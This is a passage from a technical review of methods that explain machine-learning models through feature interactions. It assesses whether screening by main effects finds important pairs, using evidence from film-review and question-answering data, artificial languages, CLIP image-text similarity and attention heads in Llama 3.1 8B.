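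The comparison provides less evidence about language models than the number of data sets suggests. Only one of the 54 involves language, a film-review classifier with 14 features. Twenty-five have more than 25 features, and in 24 of those the model being explained is an ensemble of decision trees, for which exact interactions are easy to compute. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that a tree-based method may have an advantage in imitating another tree-based model.

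Thies and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with a term for every pair, without using main effects to decide where to look. Even in this setting, which favours hierarchical search, the regression was more accurate than the trees for pairwise Banzhaf interactions on some data sets, including a crime data set with 101 features. However, the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the sets.

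### How sparse the interactions are

Butler and colleagues' figure of about 200 coefficients describes how far one can shorten an explanation that the trees have already fitted, so it excludes any interactions the trees missed. Ren and colleagues' theorem on sparse interactions also offers little reassurance, since at 500 features its bound is larger than the number of pairs.

Kang and colleagues' regressions on all sets up to a given size allow a more direct check on shorter inputs. The increase in R² from one size to the next estimates how much variance the sets of the larger size explain.

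| Input | Single features | Pairs | Triples | Larger sets or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 75% | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 22% | not fitted | 10%, including triples |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 25% | 14% | 23% |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 49% | 17% | 6% | 28% |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 45% | 14% | not fitted | 41%, including triples |
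| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 24% | not fitted | 47%, including triples |

Main effects explain most of the variance in the film reviews, and pairs explain most of the rest. For the question-answering dataset DROP, however, all the main effects and pairs together leave nearly half of the variance unexplained. A shortage of masks can explain only a little of this gap, because there were more than 21,000 masks for fewer than 2,000 pairs. Most of the missing variance must come from interactions among three or more words.

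SPEX searches for such larger sets, but on the same passages it reached only 0.58, compared with 0.53 for the regression on pairs. The remaining variance is either spread over many small coefficients or comes from sets too large for SPEX to decode. In both cases, a short list of low-order interactions does not describe the output. Changing the first stage would not help with this, although screening could still find the strongest pairs.

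Butler and colleagues measured hierarchy on two tasks, neither of which was question answering. Their evidence comes partly from film reviews, where main effects are strong, and leaves out the tasks where screening for interactions would be most useful.

### Rules that require two symbols to match

Language tasks can also contain pairs of features that interact without having main effects. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones. In one artificial language, a string is well formed if its first two symbols are identical, whatever follows. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, so they must have learned to compare the two symbols.

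As with a parity, whether a mask reveals a main effect depends on the filler. If the network accepts two fillers as a match but rejects a filler next to a real symbol, both averaged main effects are zero in a well-formed string. If it rejects both pairings, the two symbols behave like an AND and a screen can detect them.

Jumelet and Zuidema compared several interaction methods and fillers on such networks, and the results varied widely. They warn that success on small artificial languages may not predict success on natural language. The example therefore shows that a trained network can hold such a rule, but not how often a large language model relies on one.

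### Models that compare an image with a text

CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately, each as a list of numbers. It scales the two lists to the same magnitude, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds the products to get a similarity score. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) points out that every term of the score is therefore a product of a value from the image and a value from the text. Single-feature scores cannot show which part of the image goes with which word.

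A simplified model shows what this does to sparsity. Ignore the scaling, and suppose that each kept patch i adds a vector uᵢ to the image's encoding and each kept word j adds a vector wⱼ to the caption's. The score is then

f = Σ uᵢ · wⱼ, summed over all kept patches i and kept words j.

Every patch interacts with every word unless their vectors are perpendicular. With 196 patches and 30 words, that makes 5,880 interactions. Some may be much larger than others, but the model's form doesn't make most of them zero.

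Hierarchy holds more often than a sum of pure products might suggest. If masks keep each word with probability p, patch i has a main effect of p · Σⱼ uᵢ·wⱼ, because each product contributes only when both its patch and its word are kept. This main effect is zero only when the patch's interactions cancel. For example, if a caption mentions a dog and a cat, a patch showing the dog might add 0.2 to the score through "dog" and subtract 0.2 through "cat". Its main effect would then be zero, although it takes part in two interactions. Moeller and colleagues find that CLIP models both raise the score for matching objects and lower it for mismatches.

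Main-effect-first screening is already used on these models. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) fit scores for individual features and pairs of features. An input with 196 patches and 30 words has 25,425 pairs, so by default they keep the 72 features with the largest single-feature scores and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them. They prove that a feature's single-feature score equals its own term plus p times the sum of its interactions. The dog patch would score zero if it had no term of its own, and the filter would drop it.

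Baniecki and colleagues also suggest masks that keep more than half of the features, so that images remain recognisable. Keeping each feature with a higher probability p strengthens the main effects of an AND, such as a patch and the word it matches, which makes these interactions easier for the filter to find. It also weakens the main effects of an OR, so interactions between two patches that carry the same information become harder to find.

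They offer an alternative that involves no main effects: fitting only the 5,880 pairs of one patch and one word. This uses the model's known structure to choose which pairs to leave out. It omits interactions within the image or within the caption, but it would keep both interactions of the dog patch. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same kind of pairwise fit to a medical similarity model.

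With separate encoders, an analyst can also encode 100 masked images and 100 masked captions and combine them into 10,000 similarity scores. These scores provide less information than scores from 10,000 independent masks, because each masked image is reused in 100 of them, but they require only 200 encodings. Screening then saves computation mainly by making the regression smaller.

Moeller and colleagues' method uses access to the weights to avoid both the screen and the regression. It computes one table of slopes for each encoder, averaged along a line from a black image or an empty caption to the actual input. Multiplying the two tables gives a score for every patch-word pair.

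Thies and colleagues tested CLIP on 200 captioned images with about 60 to 72 features each. Uncorrected trees gave better explanations than either the pairwise regression or ProxySPEX at the same number of calls. The correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the explanations. Exact interactions are unknown for these inputs, so the researchers measured how well the explanations predict the effect of adding and removing features. This measure does not show whether the trees missed pairs like those of the dog patch.

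### Tests on larger language models

The hierarchy measurements used a small language model, and evidence from larger ones is indirect. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using as features its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. A mask switches off some of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, and the output is the model's accuracy on 120 history questions.

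ProxySPEX used 5,000 random masks to choose which attention heads to keep. At every number of heads tested, the reduced models answered new questions more accurately than models whose heads were chosen by a lasso on single heads. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the fitted variance in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. A search by main effects alone would therefore miss more in those layers, although the results do not show how often interacting heads lacked main effects.

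*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives contrary evidence for a simpler task. It uses only main effects to look for the five attention heads that matter most for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, and tests the choice by switching those heads off. Its method did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, and it searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched 96.

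That comparison shows that main effects can be enough to find a few influential components. It does not show that interactions between heads are unimportant, because ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original number of evaluations. Finding the pairs that work together is a different task, and neither experiment compares a main-effect screen with a search over all pairs on that task.
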